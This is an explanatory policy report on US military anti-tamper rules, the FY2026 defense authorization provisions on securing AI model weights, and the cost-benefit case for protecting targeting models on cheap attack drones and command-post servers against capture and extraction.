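Anti-tamper is engineering meant to prevent or delay the reverse engineering of military technology that is lost, stolen or exported. In February 1999, the Pentagon told the military services to start using it. Huber and Scott described it as "a relatively new set of technologies" in *The Role and Nature of Anti-Tamper Techniques in U.S. Defense Acquisition*. Typical techniques include encrypting a weapon's software and coating its chips with an opaque layer that is hard to remove without damaging them.

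Under the policy, a program manager decides which parts of a weapon are critical, meaning their loss would weaken the US military's advantage. The manager then asks intelligence agencies to identify who might try to reverse-engineer those parts, and chooses protection to match the threat. The first decision matters most because a weapon with no critical parts needs no anti-tamper protection.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that managers were inconsistent in deciding which technologies to protect. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2004) describes two military services that used the same critical technology, but only one protected it at first. An intelligence official thought an enemy who took apart the unprotected system could have learned how to defeat both. One manager listed 400 critical technologies in a single system, and an intelligence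 agency cut the list to about 50. Another manager decided a weapon needed no protection because none of its critical technology was classified, but the policy also covers unclassified technology.

Four years later, GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008) reported that one program office could still call a technology critical when another did not. The services also used different definitions. The Army counted only state-of-the-art technology as critical program information, while the Navy counted software and put hardware in a separate category. The Navy was building a database to let managers compare their decisions, but the Air Force and the Missile Defense Agency weren't contributing to it. In later steps, some managers received contradictory intelligence about the threat, and four of the five programs with experience choosing protection struggled to decide how much was enough.

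In July 2008, the Pentagon issued an instruction that assigned responsibility for a shared database and for training. GAO counted three of its five 2004 recommendations as carried out. The department never carried out the other two, which were to keep checking how well its general-purpose anti-tamper techniques worked and to study whether its anti-tamper program had enough people and money.

Two Department of Defense documents from 2015, both last amended in 2020, contain the main current rules. The directive *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015) calls for "cost-effective, risk-based protections". It covers urgent wartime purchases and exports, so a drone isn't exempt just because the Army needs it quickly. The instruction *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification and Protection* (2015) requires programs to give similar technology similar protection. The old confusion over definitions remains,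 however. A speaker at a conference of NDIA (2023), a defense industry association, counted more than 100 policy documents that used the term "critical program information", with several different definitions.

### Are model weights critical program information?

Neither document mentions model weights. The instruction defines critical program information as elements of a weapon's capability that contribute to US forces' technical advantage. It gives software algorithms and specific hardware as examples, but doesn't limit the definition to them. A manager can therefore include a model's weights but doesn't have to.

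Under DAU's *Critical Program Information Risk Assessment*, a training guide for Pentagon buyers, something may qualify as critical program information if it provides a clear technological advantage in combat, if another program has already listed it, or if it uses a critical method that is unique to the United States and has no substitute. Unmodified commercial products don't qualify, and neither do target locations and routes, which other security rules cover.

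By these tests, a public object detector that runs unchanged on a drone isn't critical program information. A detector trained on secret photographs of a new missile launcher probably is, because an enemy couldn't make one without similar photographs.

Most AI models on drones are probably somewhere in between. The developer starts with a public detector and trains it further on pictures of tanks and trucks. Many countries can do that, so an enemy who copies the model gains little technology. But he can use it to find out what the rest of the fleet will miss. The directive says anti-tamper is also meant to impede "countermeasure development", which would include finding those weaknesses. So one manager could reasonably leave the model off the list because any competent enemy could build one, and another could include it because its capture would make the whole fleet less effective.

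The guide also tells managers to assume by default that a weapon has the highest level of exposure to an enemy, the same as one sold abroad. That is realistic for a one-way attack drone, since some warheads will fail to explode.

### What Congress ordered in 2025

Congress named model weights in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Pentagon 180 days to put in place a department-wide AI cybersecurity policy, which must address threats including model tampering, data leakage and model extraction. The section also ordered a review of current practice, with a report due on August 31, 2026.

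U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a security framework that the Pentagon must then apply to its contractors. It covers technology including source code, training data and "numerical parameters (including model weights)". Security must be proportional to the risk posed by theft or tampering. The framework must give priority to the most capable AI systems, and its strictest requirements must offer protection similar to that of national security systems, the government's computers for intelligence, military command and weapons.

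The section also directs the Secretary of Defense to weigh the security benefits against the harm of slowing AI development. People who want strong protection for cheap drones can therefore cite it when they argue about the risk of theft, and drone makers can cite it when they object to delay.

Section 1513 lists insiders, suppliers, tampering and theft, but doesn't mention capture in combat. Its contract requirements apply to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. Those requirements could still help indirectly, because an enemy who can steal weights from a contractor's network doesn't need to capture a drone.

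Two other provisions affect what a captured drone might hold. Section 6601 orders the NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft by foreign states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Section 1532 bars the department from using AI systems from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea without a waiver. That rules out most use of the Chinese open-weight models that GovAI thought US forces might have to fall back on.

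### What had arrived by December 2026

As of early December 2026, none of the policy, the framework or the report due in August appears to be public, though the Pentagon may have sent Congress some of this privately. Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework, only for a status update by June 16, 2026, as *CMMC for AI?* by the law firm Crowell & Moring points out. *Binders won’t stop bullets*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, noted that the June deadline had passed but didn't report whether Congress had received the update.

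The framework may take years. Congress wanted the Pentagon to build it on an existing program, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which checks how well contractors protect sensitive government information. That program began with a law for fiscal 2020 and started to take effect only recently. Its second phase was due on November 10, 2026, but the Pentagon suspended it on July 13 to look for ways to reduce the burden on companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*.

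A House subcommittee's draft in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would create a program to report, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The program could help after a capture if units had to report a lost model to the engineers who maintain it, but the bill's summary doesn't mention captured equipment. The draft would also speed up approval of new AI models on the department's shared AI platforms and require a policy for quickly retesting autonomous weapons. Quick retesting would matter a great deal to an owner trying to replace a captured model.

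### Security levels designed for data centers

In May 2024, Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND proposed five security levels for the weights of the most advanced AI models, each defined by the attackers it should stop. Companies kept these weights mostly in data centers.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
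| 4 | Most operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

Much of the advice that goes with these levels can't work on a drone. Nevo and colleagues recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely guarded systems and limiting who has access to them. An army that puts a model on 60,000 drones has 60,000 copies of the weights, and anyone who captures a drone has unlimited physical access to its copy.

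The ranking of attackers is still useful because a designer who applies it has to decide which attackers the drone must resist. Protection against a soldier with a laptop can be cheap, but stopping a state laboratory may be impractical on a small drone. The levels fit the contractor's network much better, since that network holds the same weights and is in a guarded building.

### The argument over cheap drones

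The Pentagon's largest purchase of small attack drones is the Drone Dominance Program, which holds a series of competitions called Gauntlets. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reports that the department planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of the second Gauntlet, and more than 200,000 in all by 2027. The request to companies, S2MARTS's *Drone Dominance Program* (2026), fixed the price at $4,500 for a long-range drone and $3,500 for a close-quarters one. A warhead costs another $3,250. The Pentagon originally planned for the price of a drone to fall from $5,000 in the first round to $2,300 in the last, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*.

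Many of these drones may carry AI models. The request lists automatic target recognition and the ability to continue a mission after losing the link among the features that could distinguish a drone from others, but it doesn't require either.

To enter the second competition, a drone had to pass tests of stable flight, its training warhead and its command link. Its parts also had to come from approved countries. This rule was stricter than the law required and may well have raised prices, so the Pentagon is willing to pay for some kinds of security on a cheap drone. The request also has a separate section on security.

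No prominent official appears to have argued in public for certified protection on every small drone, but the Pentagon's rules support the idea. Under those rules, managers are to assume high exposure and give similar technology similar protection. If a company puts the same targeting model in a $4,500 drone and a $1 million missile, an enemy can learn the missile's weaknesses from the drone. The intelligence official described this same problem to GAO in 2004. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports section 1513, argues in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that good AI policy "doesn't require choosing between innovation and security". But the group was writing about the law as a whole, and the choice is harder to avoid on a drone with a fixed price.

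Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth is the best-known advocate of buying cheap drones quickly. He has said that the program will "drive costs down and capabilities up". In October 2026 he sought $50 billion to expand production of autonomous systems, according to *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026). GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* notes that the department's January 2026 AI strategy also prioritizes speed. But Hegseth's definition of responsible AI includes using it "securely", as Lawfare points out.

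GAO's 2004 cases help explain why a drone maker would resist anti-tamper requirements. Two programs estimated that protection would raise their costs by about 10 percent. A contractor on another program estimated a cost of $3,372 per unit, and anti-tamper work contributed to a six-month delay in that program. One program tried a general-purpose coating that made its system malfunction, and the fix a national laboratory suggested melted key components.

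A six-month delay could ruin a Drone Dominance supplier. The winners of the second competition had five months to deliver all their drones. After that they would lose 20 percent of the payment, and after eight months the government could cancel the rest of the order. A tamper-detecting enclosure and its battery would also add weight, so the drone would have to carry fewer fuel cells, carry less explosive or fly a shorter distance.

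NSA-certified encryption also complicates exports, because it generally can't go to a foreign army without the US government's approval. GAO described an international program that had already lost 60 days waiting for an estimate of its anti-tamper costs. But anti-tamper protection can make exports easier. One of the directive's stated purposes is to let the United States sell weapons abroad without giving away their technology.

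Drone makers can also argue that a model will be out of date before an enemy can use it. If the owner replaces the model every two months and an enemy laboratory needs three months to extract it, the laboratory gets only an old version. This argument is weaker if the new model has the same flaws as the old one, and it fails if the drone's storage is unencrypted, because the enemy can then copy the model on the first day.

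Some buyers may already have decided against protection. In *What information is available on low cost tactical drone systems*, DSIAC, a Defense Department information center, asks for an $800 drone to attack other drones and lists "Encryption: none" among its criteria. That criterion may refer only to the radio link. The drone might also spend most of its time over friendly territory, since its range is 3 kilometers, and an enemy is less likely to recover it there.

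### How reliable protection has to be

Suppose the enemy captures a drone on 2 percent of sorties. The chance of getting through 100 sorties without a capture is 0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 13 percent. The chance of at least one capture is therefore

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

As with the erasure triggers, one failure is enough to expose a model that the whole fleet shares. The table shows the chance of at least one failure, given the share of captured drones on which the protection works. It assumes that each drone's protection succeeds or fails independently.

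| Share of captured drones on which protection works | Chance of exposure in 100 sorties | In 1,000 sorties | In 60,000 sorties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 18% | 86% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 2% | 18% | Over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 0.2% | 2% | 70% |

If the army flies all 60,000 one-way drones once, the enemy captures about 1,200 of them. Even if the protection fails once in a thousand captures, the enemy will probably get the model. The army could reduce the risk by giving each batch of 1,000 drones a different model, but it would have to train and test 60 models.

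An erasure trigger may fail on one drone because of the way it crashed, so it is fair to assume that trigger failures are independent. That assumption is poor for encryption, because a laboratory that finds a flaw in the start-up software can open every captured drone that runs it. If the design has no usable flaw and the key isn't on board, the laboratory may fail on all 1,200. For encryption, the number of captures therefore matters less than whether the enemy finds a flaw before the owner replaces the model.

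### What protection is worth on a drone and on a server

The value of protecting a drone's model depends on the cost of replacing the model and the damage the enemy does in the meantime. No public figures exist for either, so the example below uses assumed ones.

Suppose training, testing and distributing a replacement model takes a month and costs $2 million. During that month the army uses 5,000 drones, and camouflage designed with the captured model makes an extra 10 percent of them miss. A long-range drone and its warhead cost $7,750, so the 500 wasted drones cost about $3.9 million, bringing the total loss to about $5.9 million.

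That comes to $98 per drone across 60,000 drones, so even perfect protection would be worth no more than that. If the enemy did the same thing to four models in a row, the limit would rise to about $390.

Turning on the encryption and secure boot that a commercial module already has could well cost less than $98 per drone, because most of the engineering is done once for the whole fleet. At $3,372 per drone, the contractor's estimate in GAO's report, protection would cost $202 million, enough for the Pentagon to buy about 50,000 more drones. That estimate is more than 20 years old and comes from an unnamed system, so protection designed for a small drone might be much cheaper. But the cost would have to be lower by a factor of nearly nine for the protection to pay for itself, even in the four-model case.

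The calculation leaves out the soldiers a missed tank might kill, and it assumes that only the drones use the model. If a $1 million missile uses the same model, about 200 extra misses would justify spending $202 million on protection. A manager can avoid that risk more cheaply by giving the missile a different model.

Command-post servers are a very different case. Suppose the Army has 200 that cost $50,000 each, and the enemy captures 1 percent of them each year for five years.

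| | Strike drone | Command-post server |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price of one | $3,500 to $4,500 | $50,000 |
| Number in use | 60,000 | 200 |
| Number captured | 1,200 | 10 |
| Protection at $3,372 each, as a share of the price | 75 to 96% | 7% |
| Total cost of protection | $202 million | $0.7 million |
| Cost per captured device | $169,000 | $67,000 |
| What the enemy gains from each further capture | Little, if the model is the same | Different documents |

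Protection is worth buying for the server if keeping a captured server's contents secret is worth more than $67,000 to its owner. War plans or informants' names are easily worth more than that. Imperfect protection is still useful because each server holds different documents, so protection that works on nine out of ten captured servers prevents roughly nine-tenths of the harm. The same success rate would prevent almost none of the harm on drones that share a model, since a captor needs only one copy.

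This changes if the servers all hold the weights of the same closed commercial language model. If the enemy captures ten servers and the protection works nine times out of ten, there is a 65 percent chance that the enemy gets the weights from at least one of them. The developer may have spent billions of dollars on the model and can't make the stolen copy useless by releasing a new one. Under section 1513, models like these would be the first candidates for the strictest protection, while a small detector on a $4,500 drone could reasonably get much less.
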